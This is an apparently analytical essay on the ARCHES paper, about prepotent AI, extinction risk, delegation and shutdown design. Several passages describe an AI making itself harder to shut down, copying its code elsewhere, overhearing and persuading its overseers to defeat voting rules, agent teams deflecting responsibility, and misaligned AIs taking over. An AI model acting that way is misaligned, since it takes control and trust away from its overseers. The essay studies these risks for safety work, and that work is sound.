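Critch and Krueger support their conclusion by arguing that an "arbitrarily generated" prepotent AI would probably be unsurvivable, just as an arbitrarily generated planet would be. The comparison is fair for a random system, but AI systems, unlike planets, have developers who shape them. Developers train their systems on human writing, test them on people, and try to sell them to customers who don't want products that endanger their lives.

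ARCHES acknowledges that this is the argument's weak point, since the danger depends on the distribution from which the AI comes, and that distribution depends on how much effort humanity puts into safety. The argument therefore establishes a starting point, the risk if nobody works on safety, but not the risk from any system that a company is likely to release.

The risk also depends on the kind of algorithm. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that advanced imitation learners, which learn to act as a human would, probably would not cause human extinction. They rebut six opposing arguments, most of which involve a subroutine that takes over the learner's behaviour for its own ends. If they are right, this family of powerful systems is much safer than a system chosen at random. But many imitation learners running factories for rival owners could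 still pollute the Earth as human managers do, and do it faster. Developers also train today's leading systems partly by trial and error, which can take their behaviour well beyond imitation.

Systems can be far from random and still be lethal. Critch and Tsimerman tell a story in which nobody intends to kill anyone at first. Language models take over business correspondence, then humanoid robots become common, and some countries grant them legal rights. Robots become the main producers and consumers in the world economy and outnumber human voters. In more and more regions, covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and pollution rises to levels toxic to humans but harmless to machines. The robots kill some people who protest violently, and most of the rest starve within a few years of the end of agriculture. The story, whose dates start in 2026, shows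 only that such a sequence of events is coherent. But each change to the land serves an ordinary economic purpose, and pursuing that purpose steadily erodes something humans need, which a random change might not have affected.

This suggests a narrower and better version of the fragility argument, which applies only when no one is looking after human survival. Critch and Krueger often use it this way. For example, an AI might become prepotent through the combined work of groups that never coordinated, so nobody has tried to make the combination safe. Or developers might not realize that their system is prepotent, and so plan their safety work for one that isn't.

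### Are humans really so fragile?

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, doubts that humans are easy to wipe out. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he describes how he, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed for AI to kill them all. They tested it against three threats:

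- **Nuclear war.** Even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive and could rebuild the population.
- **Disease.** A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough. A combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100 percent, but AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.
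- **Climate change.** Ordinary warming would leave somewhere to live, if only near the poles. A few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would not. That is less than the mass of plastic that humans produce each year.

Vermeer concludes that AI could conceivably cause extinction, but that none of the scenarios considered could happen by accident. An AI would have to aim at extinction, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help it, hide what it was doing, and keep operating after society collapsed.

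His results support half of the fragility argument. People can survive enormous damage from a single event, but a modest amount of the wrong gas, left in the atmosphere for centuries, would kill everyone. His claim about accidents is harder to apply, because he examined ways an AI might attack humanity, while the argument concerns side effects of a transformation that people can no longer stop, when nobody can shut down the chemical plants as temperatures rise. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* makes the related point that once humans have lost control they will probably not get it back, so an AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans.

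Ryan Greenblatt raises a different doubt, though he accepts that humans are fragile. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he supposes that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power. If they had no reason to keep people alive, he thinks everyone would die, probably as a byproduct of industrial expansion that might boil the oceans or dismantle the biosphere for materials. But sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so even a very slight preference for human survival could be enough for the AIs to spare them.

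Greenblatt thinks it about 85 percent likely that the AIs would have some such motive, either because they care a little themselves or because others would trade with them for human lives. He puts the chance that a slight motive would not be enough at around 20 percent. That leaves roughly a 70 percent chance that slight motives exist and suffice, and he adds something for the chance that the AIs care much more. After accounting for deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that want to kill people, he arrives at about a 25 percent chance of extinction, given a takeover. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. One reader who followed the same reasoning could not get above 10 to 15 percent for the chance that AIs would care even a little.

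The numbers are guesses, but they point to a gap in the fragility argument. Even though most possible states of the Earth may be deadly, a powerful system could reach one of the rare safe ones with almost no effort, if anything inclined it to. One of Greenblatt's exceptions closely fits Critch's worries. A single AI in control could protect humans with few resources, but if many AIs compete in an industrial race and can't coordinate, any one that paused to protect humans might lose a substantial share of its resources to the others.

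Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, objects that people would fight back as industry expanded over them, so he finds it unlikely that they would die passively and incidentally. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. If he is right, the main danger comes from conflict over control, and knowing the chemical conditions for human life does little to predict who would win.

### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

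Critch and Krueger say that more and better coordinated effort would lower the risk that prepotent AI is unsurvivable, but that nobody can say by how much without a rigorous theory of what keeps humanity safe. They decline to estimate how much effort would be enough, and point to two bodies of research on dangerous technology that suggest opposite answers.

The pessimistic view comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's 1984 theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that serious accidents are to be expected in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that operators don't foresee. In a tightly coupled one, each failure quickly sets off the next, leaving no time to step in. Safety devices can make matters worse by adding more interacting parts. If AI turned the whole world into a system of this kind, catastrophic failure would be the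 default.

Research on high-reliability organisations, such as air traffic control centres and aircraft carrier crews, gives grounds for optimism. These organisations run hazardous operations for decades with very few serious accidents. Their staff train constantly, report small errors and treat near misses as warnings.

Even the optimistic research is only limited reassurance, because prepotent AI would have to stay safe indefinitely. An operation with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year has about a 95 percent chance of getting through 50 years without one, but only about a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000. Reliable organisations also learn from their own and others' failures, and can shut down while they work out what went wrong. Nobody could shut down a prepotent AI, and if it were unsurvivable, no humans would be left to learn from the failure.

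Krueger has since become much more definite about the level of effort he wants. In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, Krueger (2026) wrote that without a change of course, AI would surpass human intelligence across the board in roughly five years, and that human disempowerment and extinction "could be more likely than not". He called for an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems and said that other measures would not reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The essay goes well beyond ARCHES, but it is only a few paragraphs long and gives little argument for these odds.

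### Could prepotent AI be good for people?

Critch and Krueger accept that humanity might survive handing control of the Earth to a prepotent AI if AI researchers as a whole worked on preserving human existence. But they call the attempt "an unnecessary risk from many perspectives" and ask why people would not instead build highly beneficial AI that isn't prepotent.

Critch told the Future of Life Institute more bluntly that humanity should never make prepotent AI. He pictured the conditions for life as a set of knobs. Humans don't set them perfectly, but as long as people control them, they can notice a mistake and gradually correct it. He also valued having many off switches in many hands, because if half of humanity were dead, the other half would probably act against the cause if they still could.

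He knew many people who wanted the opposite, a machine powerful enough to control the Earth and protect humans from their own destructiveness. He thought their reasoning made sense, but that anyone who tried this and failed would kill everybody. He thought some of them underestimated the difficulty because they were used to thinking about one AI that serves one person, though he added that he might be the one who was confused.

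Each side is comparing the risk that the guardian turns out to be unsurvivable with the risk that humans who stay in control destroy themselves by some other means. The fragility argument addresses only the first risk. Someone who thinks that nuclear war or engineered disease is very likely to end humanity could accept all its premises and still want to take the chance on the guardian.

Another objection is that prepotence may be unavoidable, because a ban on prepotent AI would have to hold everywhere and forever, and a ban that nobody can escape begins to look prepotent itself. Under the definition in ARCHES, such a ban need not be prepotent, because humans could repeal a treaty they enforce themselves if they all agreed to. It would become prepotent only if machines enforced it and kept enforcing it after everybody wanted it to end.

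Competition is a more serious problem for Critch's position. A developer who refuses to build prepotent AI does not prevent a rival from building it, and AI can become prepotent without anyone deciding to make it so. Stoppable AI also has its own dangers, since people can more easily turn it into a weapon and may use it more rashly because they expect to be able to undo the results. These problems do not make prepotent AI safe, but they do mean that building something else is a complete answer only if everyone does it.

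Some people might accept prepotence and be content to live as well-kept pets if the machines were kind enough. Critch's interviewer suggested instead that prepotence might be incompatible with alignment because people value their autonomy. Critch thought it possible that, with enough reflection, humanity would decide that anything it can't stop is fundamentally wrong. This disagreement is about what makes a life good, so facts about the human need for oxygen and water can't resolve it.

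### What the extinction threshold leaves out

Like its definition of existential risk, the definition of misalignment in ARCHES leaves out permanent tyranny and endless misery, as long as people survive. Critch's interviewer found it strange that futures worse than extinction might not count as misalignment, and Critch replied that this was why he preferred the term "unsurvivable".

Critch and Krueger deliberately left out two kinds of future that Bostrom counts as existential risks. These are "permanent stagnation", in which civilization never reaches technological maturity, and "flawed realization", in which it reaches maturity in a dismal and irreparable way. Including them would have meant saying what makes a future good enough, when people's preferences are unclear, change over time and conflict. Critch and Krueger also thought that few readers would expect the word "existential" to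 cover such futures.

*Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a reader's digest of ARCHES, says the threshold "obviously misses some very bad outcomes" but uses the fragility argument to justify it. If nearly every prepotent AI that isn't properly aligned kills everyone, ignoring the few that don't does little harm. So how much the threshold leaves out depends on how strong the fragility argument is.

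Greenblatt's estimates in the Redwood Research notes suggest that Critch and Krueger's definition of misaligned AI leaves out a great deal. He expects some humans to survive about three-quarters of misaligned takeovers, though around a third of people would die on average even then, and the survivors would lose all power over their future. An AI that cared about them only slightly might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping them alive in a shelter. The definition would not count that AI as misaligned as long as the shelter kept them alive.

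## Delegation and its four cases

Critch and Krueger drew the line at extinction, so they could call an AI misaligned without saying what would make one aligned with all of humanity. They still needed a way to talk about people and the AI systems that work for them, and they chose the word "delegation" over the usual "alignment". People delegate a task when they hand responsibility for it to one or more AI systems.

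### Why delegation and not alignment

"Aligned" has a fairly clear meaning for one person and one AI system. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had a good definition of "intent alignment", the problem of making sure a system intends to help its user.

The meaning of alignment is much less clear with several people, as in Critch's example of a system that accepts a risk of death for everybody in exchange for longer lives. He rarely used the phrase "multi-multi alignment" because he thought the concept "almost doesn't make sense". He thought most people who talk about alignment want AI to be "basically good for basically everybody", but don't notice how much they disagree about what that means because nobody spells it out.

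The word also becomes unclear when one person uses several systems. Critch and Krueger point out that it could mean that each system is aligned with its stakeholder, or that the whole collection is. Jones (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of agents on the same kinds of work, including software for sepsis triage and a news recommender, and found that the safe behaviour of individual agents could fail to carry over to the team. Agents in teams were less likely to check for failures of the whole system and more likely to ignore problems or deflect responsibility for them, which a developer could have missed by testing the agents one at a time.

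"Delegation" describes something people do, so it applies equally to any number of people and systems. Like the term "AI system", it doesn't require a machine to have beliefs or desires. Critch and Krueger also wanted to keep attention on the humans who are accountable for what they delegate.

Critch also expected AI to enter society through delegation, because people resist giving anyone absolute power but hand over particular tasks all the time. In his example, Microsoft receives 10,000 customer-service emails in a day and pays OpenAI to summarise what the customers want. If the summaries are wrong, Microsoft's programmers may fix the wrong things, and no one is solely responsible for the result. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that if countries could avoid militarising AI, existential safety would be a matter of defining steps of delegation that preserve human existence and welfare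 however often people repeat them. But a series of handovers can go wrong even if each one looks sensible to the people making it. Critch allowed for this by requiring that "we define correctly correctly", but writing that definition is still most of the difficulty.

*The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* treats alignment as a special case of delegation, and says that delegation from one person to one system is essentially the alignment problem. This is nearly right, but delegation also covers what people do when a system turns out to be misaligned. For example, a manager can safely delegate to an employee whose motives she doubts if she limits his authority and can take the job back.

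The term "delegation" doesn't settle whose wishes should prevail when people disagree. Critch and Krueger suggest that many stakeholders may find it easier to agree on what counts as "misaligned" than on what counts as "aligned", since nearly everyone would consider some outcomes worse than the status quo. That gives a group outcomes to avoid, but it doesn't determine what an AI system should do in everyday decisions when its owners want different things.

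### The four cases

Critch began counting people and systems in a course he taught at Berkeley in 2018, because his students kept switching between scenarios without noticing. The number of human stakeholders always comes before the number of AI systems. Critch and Krueger's mnemonic is that humans come before AI in both history and importance.

The job of running a city's power grid can take any of the four forms:

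- **Single/single:** One electricity company hands the balancing of supply and demand to one AI system.
- **Single/multi:** The same company uses a separate system for each district, and others for its power stations and batteries.
- **Multi/single:** The company, the city government, the hospitals and a large factory jointly oversee one system.
- **Multi/multi:** Several electricity companies, along with factories and households, each have their own systems on the same network of wires.

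The technical task is much the same in each case, since someone has to match the power entering the wires with the power leaving them. Critch and Krueger expect successful single/single delegation to soon turn into the other cases, as more people seek a share of control and others copy the system.

### Comprehension, instruction and control

Critch and Krueger identify three human abilities that delegation requires. "Comprehension" is the ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do. "Instruction" is the ability to convey to the system what it should do. "Control" is the ability to keep or regain control of a situation, especially when comprehension and instruction have failed.

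ARCHES illustrates what delegation requires with the example of Alice, a chief executive, who delegates work to Bob, an employee. Alice needs a basic understanding of how Bob works and what he can do, and she has to explain her wishes in a way he will understand. Since Bob might still ignore or badly misread her, she also needs to be able to cancel his access to the computers and the building. She can also fire him, after which other employees will typically stop following his plans.

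In the interview, Critch described comprehension as information passing from Bob to Alice, and instruction as information passing from Alice to Bob. Control is for cases where this communication has broken down. For example, if his Gmail account began sending spam, he would shut it down and send his messages another way.

One could argue that pulling a plug is also an instruction, which the laws of physics ensure the machine obeys. Critch and Krueger reply that the plug is at least a very special channel, because it can override all the others. By contrast, an off command that passes through the same software that has been misinterpreting other instructions may fail when people need it.

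Delegating to an AI system differs from delegating to Bob in two ways. First, Alice can partly understand Bob by imagining herself in his position, but this doesn't work for a machine. Critch and Krueger cite a 2017 experiment by Su and colleagues with a program that classified small pictures with 86 percent accuracy. By changing one pixel, the researchers could make it misclassify about 68 percent of the pictures, with an average confidence of 73 percent in its wrong answers. Nobody would have predicted this from knowing how people see. Second, firing is more final for Bob than for software, because a working copy of the software can remain at another company.

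### When an institution counts as one stakeholder

Critch and Krueger count an institution as one stakeholder if it is unified enough, but they leave open when that is so.

One practical test of whether an organization counts as one stakeholder or several is who resolves its disagreements. Suppose an electricity company's finance director wants the grid system to run down the reserves, and its chief engineer wants it to build them up. The company is one stakeholder if it has a rule that settles the matter before an instruction reaches the system. If the system receives both instructions and has to choose between them, it has two stakeholders, whatever the company's legal status.

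By this test, an institution can be one stakeholder for some decisions and several for others. The directors may agree about routine maintenance but split over whether to cut power to a poor district during a shortage. Critch expected this kind of split inside AI companies too. He told the Future of Life Institute that only big teams would win a race to build powerful AI, and that such teams would probably include dissidents who object to using it to take over the world.

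Designers can cause problems by counting too few people or too many. A system that treats a divided company as one person will in practice obey whoever is operating it, while treating a united company as a crowd adds votes and vetoes that the company doesn't need. Even treating one person as having a single set of wishes is a simplification, since the same customer may want cheap electricity and resent the smoke from the power station.

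### When several programs count as several systems

Nearly all large software consists of parts, so a criterion is needed for when those parts count as separate AI systems. Critch and Krueger use "operational separation", which requires that the units run on physically or virtually separate computing resources, and that a lot of information flows within each unit but relatively little between them. The criterion has no numerical threshold, so borderline cases are unavoidable.

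Critch and Krueger reject the simpler approach of treating the whole collection as one agent and asking whether that agent is aligned. This approach hides the hard part, which is dividing up the work and balancing each unit's freedom against the functioning of the group. Physical limits on communication also mean that very large computer systems will almost certainly have separate units at some scale. Critch and Krueger recommend a mathematical model called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, in which several decision-makers pursue one shared objective, but each sees only part of the situation and must act on what it has seen. Such a group can fail badly even though its members have no conflict of interest.

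A recent fleet of agents is a good test of the criterion. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent led, the other 999 helped, and all of them ran the same model. Each worked in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, on its own virtual machine with its own files. The sandboxes connected to the outside only through a gateway, which gave the agents access to the model, a shared store of code, and a shared database where they claimed tasks and left notes.

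By the criterion of operational separation, these were 1,000 systems. Each agent had direct access to its own work but learned about another's work only from what that agent had put in the shared store or the database. They count as separate even though they all ran the same model, because the criterion concerns how information flows. Copies of one model can even work against one another. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) describes another Anthropic experiment, in which three identical copies of Claude on separate virtual machines received contradictory tasks involving the same server.

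For some purposes, though, the 1,000 agents were more like one system. Every reply from the model came through the gateway, so closing it would have stopped all of them. Copies of one model also probably share blind spots, so approval of an argument by 999 helpers would have been much weaker evidence that it was correct than approval by 999 independent experts. This mattered less in this run than it would in work that only other agents review, because the results went through a proof checker.

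People should therefore count the agents in such a fleet separately if they want to understand or coordinate it. If they only want to stop it, they may be able to treat it as one machine, provided the agents can't reach computers outside the gateway.

Commercial products can make it harder to see how many AI systems a person is delegating to. According to Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), both OpenAI and Anthropic now sell agents that can create subagents, give each of them part of a task, and assemble the results. A customer who types one request and gets one answer has no obvious reason to think of this as single/multi delegation. Vals AI compared teams with single agents for two models at two levels of effort, and found a statistically significant difference in score in only one of the four comparisons. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, so a higher bill may be the first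 sign to customers that several systems were involved.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, and do worse when they are more like long-lived peers, each with its own goals and no clear hierarchy. Unlike a group of peers, a lead agent with tool-like helpers is fairly close to one composite system.

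### One company, one system

In the single/single case, the electricity company's engineers have to predict how the grid system will behave in conditions it has rarely encountered, such as a record heatwave. They also have to tell it what they want. If they ask for as few power cuts as possible, it might allow one week-long cut to prevent ten one-minute cuts.

Control requires more than an off switch, because the city still needs electricity after the AI system is shut down. Stopping can also be dangerous, as when a self-driving car stops steering or an autopilot switches off in mid-air. Critch and Krueger treat shutdown as a special case of a handoff, a safe transfer of control to humans or other AI systems. They suggest that a safe shutdown could mean "entering a state from which a human controller can proceed safely". Whether such a state exists depends partly on the human's skill, since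 engineers who have not balanced the grid by hand for ten years may be unable to proceed safely from any state.

A system that obeys too readily is also dangerous. Critch and Krueger give the example of an AI system that runs a city's electrical grid and defers to one human on whether to shut it down. If that person makes the wrong decision, many people could suffer or die. The company needs to be able to overrule the system, but it also needs some protection against one employee's mistake.

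### One company, many systems

Now the company gives each district its own system, with others for the power stations and batteries. They all serve the same company, so their goals still don't conflict, but they have to coordinate. During a shortage, ten district systems might each plan to draw on the same battery, and each plan would be reasonable if the other nine systems weren't using it.

Critch and Krueger worry about too much coordination between machines as well as too little. Poor coordination might lead machines to waste energy or pollute. If they coordinate unexpectedly well, they might be able to bargain collectively with governments or powerful corporations, an ability nobody would have predicted by examining each machine separately.

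Shutting down a fleet can also fail in two ways that shutting down a single system cannot. One is that shutdown procedures may be safe individually but unsafe together. Suppose each district's system shuts down by handing its work to the system next door. This works if one district does it, but if every district does it at once, none has a working neighbour and the city goes dark. Critch and Krueger compare this to doctors taking sick days, since a hospital can manage without one doctor but not without all of them.

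The other failure occurs when most of the fleet stops and a few systems keep going. A system that runs a power station may be safe as long as the district systems are adjusting demand. If they stop and it continues at full output, it could overload the lines. Critch and Krueger compare this to a pilot taking off while air traffic controllers around the world are on strike. Taking off is normally safe only because other people are doing their jobs.

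Making each system stop when it loses contact with the others would deal with leftover systems, but it would make the hospital problem worse, because one broken controller could cause its neighbours to stop, then their neighbours, until the whole grid is down. A better plan would specify an order, with power stations reducing their output before the district systems give up control, and human operators taking over one district at a time. Carrying out such a plan takes time, and the company may not have much if the systems are doing damage.

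It may also be unclear whether a shutdown has worked. Critch and Krueger ask what it means to shut down a system that can first send a copy of its code to another system. Existing methods can isolate faulty machines and shut down parts of a computer network gracefully, but they seem to depend on components that follow fixed rules, whereas AI systems may have learned how to coordinate. ARCHES proposes no research directions for single/multi control and leaves readers to find some.

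### Many overseers, one system

In the multi/single case, the grid again has one system, but the company, the city government, the hospitals and the factory all have a say in running it. They may disagree about what is true as well as what they want. For example, the hospitals might expect a harsh winter and the factory a mild one. Critch and Krueger suggest that AI could help moderate such disagreements by identifying their causes and clearing up misconceptions.

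If the two sides still disagree, they may be able to agree on a plan anyway. The system could give the hospitals extra reserves if the temperature falls below a certain point, and give the factory cheap power if it doesn't. Each side expects to get what it wants, so both can sign. In 2017 Critch and Stuart Russell worked out conditions for efficient plans, meaning that no other plan would be better for one stakeholder without being worse for another, with each judging by its own beliefs. The result applies before the plan begins, but once winter arrives, one side has in effect lost a bet and may want to reopen the deal.

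A committee also needs privacy from the system it oversees. Suppose the hospitals' representative suspects the grid system is misaligned and wants to propose shutting it down. The others might vote against her, and the system might learn of the proposal and make itself harder to shut down, so she may decide it is safer to say nothing. A single owner can keep such doubts to herself, but committee members have to communicate to reach a decision, and the system could overhear them.

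A committee can first protect its private discussions with ordinary security, such as closed rooms and separate computers. Critch and Krueger add that, unlike most targets of eavesdropping, the people who design an AI system can influence how the eavesdropper behaves. Fairness researchers have developed methods to stop a program's decisions from depending on certain information about a person. Similar methods might stop a system from acting on the committee's discussions, even if it has access to them.

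A drawback of this safeguard is that the committee may not notice leaks if the system never acts on the leaked information. The secrets would accumulate, and anyone who later disabled the safeguard would have a system full of them. Critch and Krueger also acknowledge that privacy conflicts with another of their proposals. A system that has to fill in the details of a committee's instructions may need to model how the members argue and reach decisions, and that model could help it manipulate them.

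The members may want to share control of the system's execution too, so that it can't run without their continued consent. In the simplest arrangement, a program starts only after several people enter their passwords. Developers might also split a trained system into parts and give each stakeholder one. Critch and Krueger suggest that two rival institutions could trade such rights, each giving the other some control over its own use of a risky technology.

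Shared control can fail if members use their power so often that the system becomes useless. Someone who gained access to a member's controls could also threaten to black out the city, so Critch and Krueger would give such controls only to highly secure and trustworthy institutions, and would make the access revocable. They also see this risk as a general argument against building AI systems whose sudden shutdown would cause widespread harm.

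### Shutdown rules for ten overseers

Critch and Krueger suggest that some systems should shut down only if every overseer agrees, and that others should shut down if any one overseer orders it. An invented example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose that ten people oversee the grid system and judge it independently. Each has a 1 percent chance of voting to stop the system when it is working properly and a 90 percent chance when it has a fault.

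If any one of the ten overseers can stop the system, a healthy system keeps running only if none of them raises a false alarm. The chance of that is 0.99^10, or about 90.4 percent, so the committee stops a healthy system about 9.6 percent of the time. If all ten must agree, they stop a faulty system only when every one of them notices the fault. The chance of that is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent.

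| Votes needed to stop the system | Chance of stopping a healthy system | Chance of stopping a faulty system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 9.6 percent | Almost 100 percent |
| 2 of 10 | 0.4 percent | Almost 100 percent |
| 6 of 10 (majority) | About 2 in 10 billion | 99.8 percent |
| 10 of 10 | Practically zero | 35 percent |

A majority rule does very well because it can tolerate five false alarms or four missed faults. Requiring two votes instead of one already removes most wrongful shutdowns.

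False alarms matter more when real faults are rare. Suppose the committee reviews the system 1,000 times and the system has a fault once. If one vote is enough to stop the system, the committee will stop it about 96 times, and about 95 of those stops will be mistakes. The city would suffer many needless blackouts, and people would probably stop taking the alarms seriously.

These figures hold only if the overseers make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they all look at the same screens. If all ten always made the same mistakes, every rule would give the same result as a single overseer, with a 1 percent chance of stopping a healthy system and a 90 percent chance of stopping a faulty one. Unanimity would then catch far more faults than it does with independent overseers, and the one-vote rule would cause far fewer wrongful shutdowns, but the majority rule would do worse on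 both counts.

Reality probably lies in between. Suppose that 5 percent of faults don't show up on anyone's screen, and that the overseers judge the rest independently, with each still catching 90 percent of faults overall. Majority rule now catches about 95 percent and unanimity about 55 percent. No voting rule can exceed 95 percent, and adding overseers who use the same screens wouldn't help. The committee would gain more from one member with a separate source of information, such as reports from engineers in the field. The same applies to a committee of AI monitors that are all copies of one model.

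An AI system might also cause the errors itself. If it persuades a single overseer that nothing is wrong, the unanimity rule cannot stop it. If it persuades three, a majority requires six of the remaining seven votes, and the chance of stopping a faulty system falls from 99.8 percent to about 85 percent. The one-vote rule is hardly affected. A system that can listen to the committee's discussions would know whom to persuade, so the committee's privacy affects how well its voting rule works.

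The arithmetic also depends on everyone agreeing on what "faulty" means. Suppose the system saves money for nine districts by repeatedly cutting power to the tenth. Nine overseers may see no fault, and a majority rule would leave the system running. The tenth district's overseer would want to be able to stop it alone. Critch and Krueger make a similar point about hiring committees, which typically reject a candidate if one member objects strongly enough, because the objection may reveal a broader problem. The overseers could compromise by letting any one of them return the grid to human operators for an hour and requiring a majority for anything longer.

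### Many companies, many systems

In the multi/multi case, each company, factory and household has its own AI system, and no committee oversees the whole grid. Owners may want to keep the details of their systems private. Critch and Krueger ask how one stakeholder can understand a system that belongs to another, and which questions to ask if it can ask only a few.

Another difficulty, Critch told the Future of Life Institute, is that nobody has settled what it means for a group to understand something. It might be enough for each member to understand it, or the members might also need to be able to hold a productive meeting about it. Ten companies could each understand their own system perfectly without any of them knowing what the ten systems would do together in a cold snap.

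Instructions that make sense separately can also conflict. If one factory tells its system to buy power when it is cheapest, the system will buy at night. If every factory does this, nighttime demand will surge and the price will rise. Any owner can switch off its own system, but that may only shift the load onto everyone else, and no one has the authority to stop all the systems.

Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared this arrangement with multi/single delegation. They gave AI agents everyday tasks for simulated users who had to share something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four test environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone.

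That is some evidence for putting the whole grid under one shared system, if results from small simulated tasks carry over to large real ones. But a shared system would bring back the committee, with its need for privacy and voting rules. It would also concentrate power in the way Critch most wanted to avoid, because one mistake by a system that controls everything can destroy everything.

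## Why one person and one system do not stay alone

One electricity company handing its grid to one AI system is an example of the simplest of the four arrangements. Critch and Krueger did not expect powerful systems to stay in this arrangement for long. Their "multiplicity thesis" is that soon after a single stakeholder can delegate effectively to a single powerful AI system, there will probably be incentives for other stakeholders to acquire a share of control, for the creators or other institutions to replicate the system's capabilities, or both.

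They describe four pathways. Two of them add people and two add systems:

- Outsiders try to own the system or share control of it, because it can have such a large effect.
- The creators fall out over how to use it. They may never have discussed this, because they weren't sure the system would work or didn't know what it would be like.
- The owners make money by selling copies.
- Rival research groups see what the system can do and build their own, out of curiosity or for profit.

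The thesis predicts only that incentives will exist, so it could be true even if one company kept a powerful system to itself forever. The thesis matters for safety if those incentives are strong enough to change who has such systems. Events since 2020 are only a partial test, because nobody has yet deployed a prepotent system, and owners might guard one much more closely than today's products.

### Outsiders who want control

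The clearest case is a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. Anthropic did not want the military to use its Claude models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. According to the online magazine Tech Policy Press, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to allow all legal uses of the models. Amodei refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued on 9 March.

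The courts have disagreed. In August a federal judge struck down the blacklisting (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different rule. The majority thought the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from doing work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

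The Pentagon and Anthropic both wanted a say in what the same system would do, as the thesis predicts, but they couldn't agree to share it. The Pentagon said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Amodei replied that his two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions (Fortune, 2026). So far the two are separating, because the appeals court's decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems. People will share a system only if they prefer that to doing without it, and a customer who can buy from a rival has less reason to compromise. The pathways that add systems can therefore weaken those that bring more people to share one system.

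Governments have also asked less of developers who release open-weight models, which anyone can download without permission. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a voluntary White House framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, which only their developers can run or license. The framework reportedly doesn't yet cover open-weight models. A government that wants some control over every copy of such a model has no single owner to negotiate with.

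### Creators who fall out

There is less evidence for splits among creators. Critch expected big AI teams to contain dissidents, and OpenAI has had at least two well-known internal disputes. A group of its researchers left over the company's direction and founded Anthropic in 2021. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within a week, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

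Neither quarrel closely matches the pathway that Critch and Krueger describe, in which creators find their system more powerful than they had planned for and disagree about what to do with it. Both were about the company's leadership and direction. In 2023 one side won, and OpenAI went on acting more or less as a single stakeholder. The people who left to found Anthropic built rival systems, so their disagreement added systems rather than overseers for an existing one.

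### Copies for sale and copies for nothing

AI companies now routinely sell the use of copies of their systems. When the Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it charged $2 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $10 per million output tokens. This was the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

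When customers pay by the token to use a model, the developer still decides which version they get and can cut them off. Even if the service has a million users, only the developer can shut it down for everyone. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run the model and alter it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that users can remove the safeguards from such a model and that nobody can recall it.

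Critch and Krueger expected owners to sell copies, but some owners have good reasons to give them away. Moonshot unveiled an earlier model, Kimi K3, on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because demand had overwhelmed its computers. It still planned to publish the weights. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that publishing them could spread K3 far beyond Moonshot's computers and help the company compete with American companies that keep their weights private.

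Even a free copy can be expensive to run. Kimi K3's weights are 2.8 trillion numbers, so most of the people who can run it have access to data-centre hardware. Owners can also hold back part of a capability. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot deliberately reduced the newer model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) before publishing its weights. Even so, AISI found that the model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, on three simulated networks for testing cyberattacks.

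### How quickly rivals catch up

The time open-weight models take to match closed ones is a good measure of replication, because once an open-weight model has a capability, using it no longer depends on any one owner's permission. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag with an index of general ability from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. For each major open-weight model, he measured the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high to the day the open model's weights became public.

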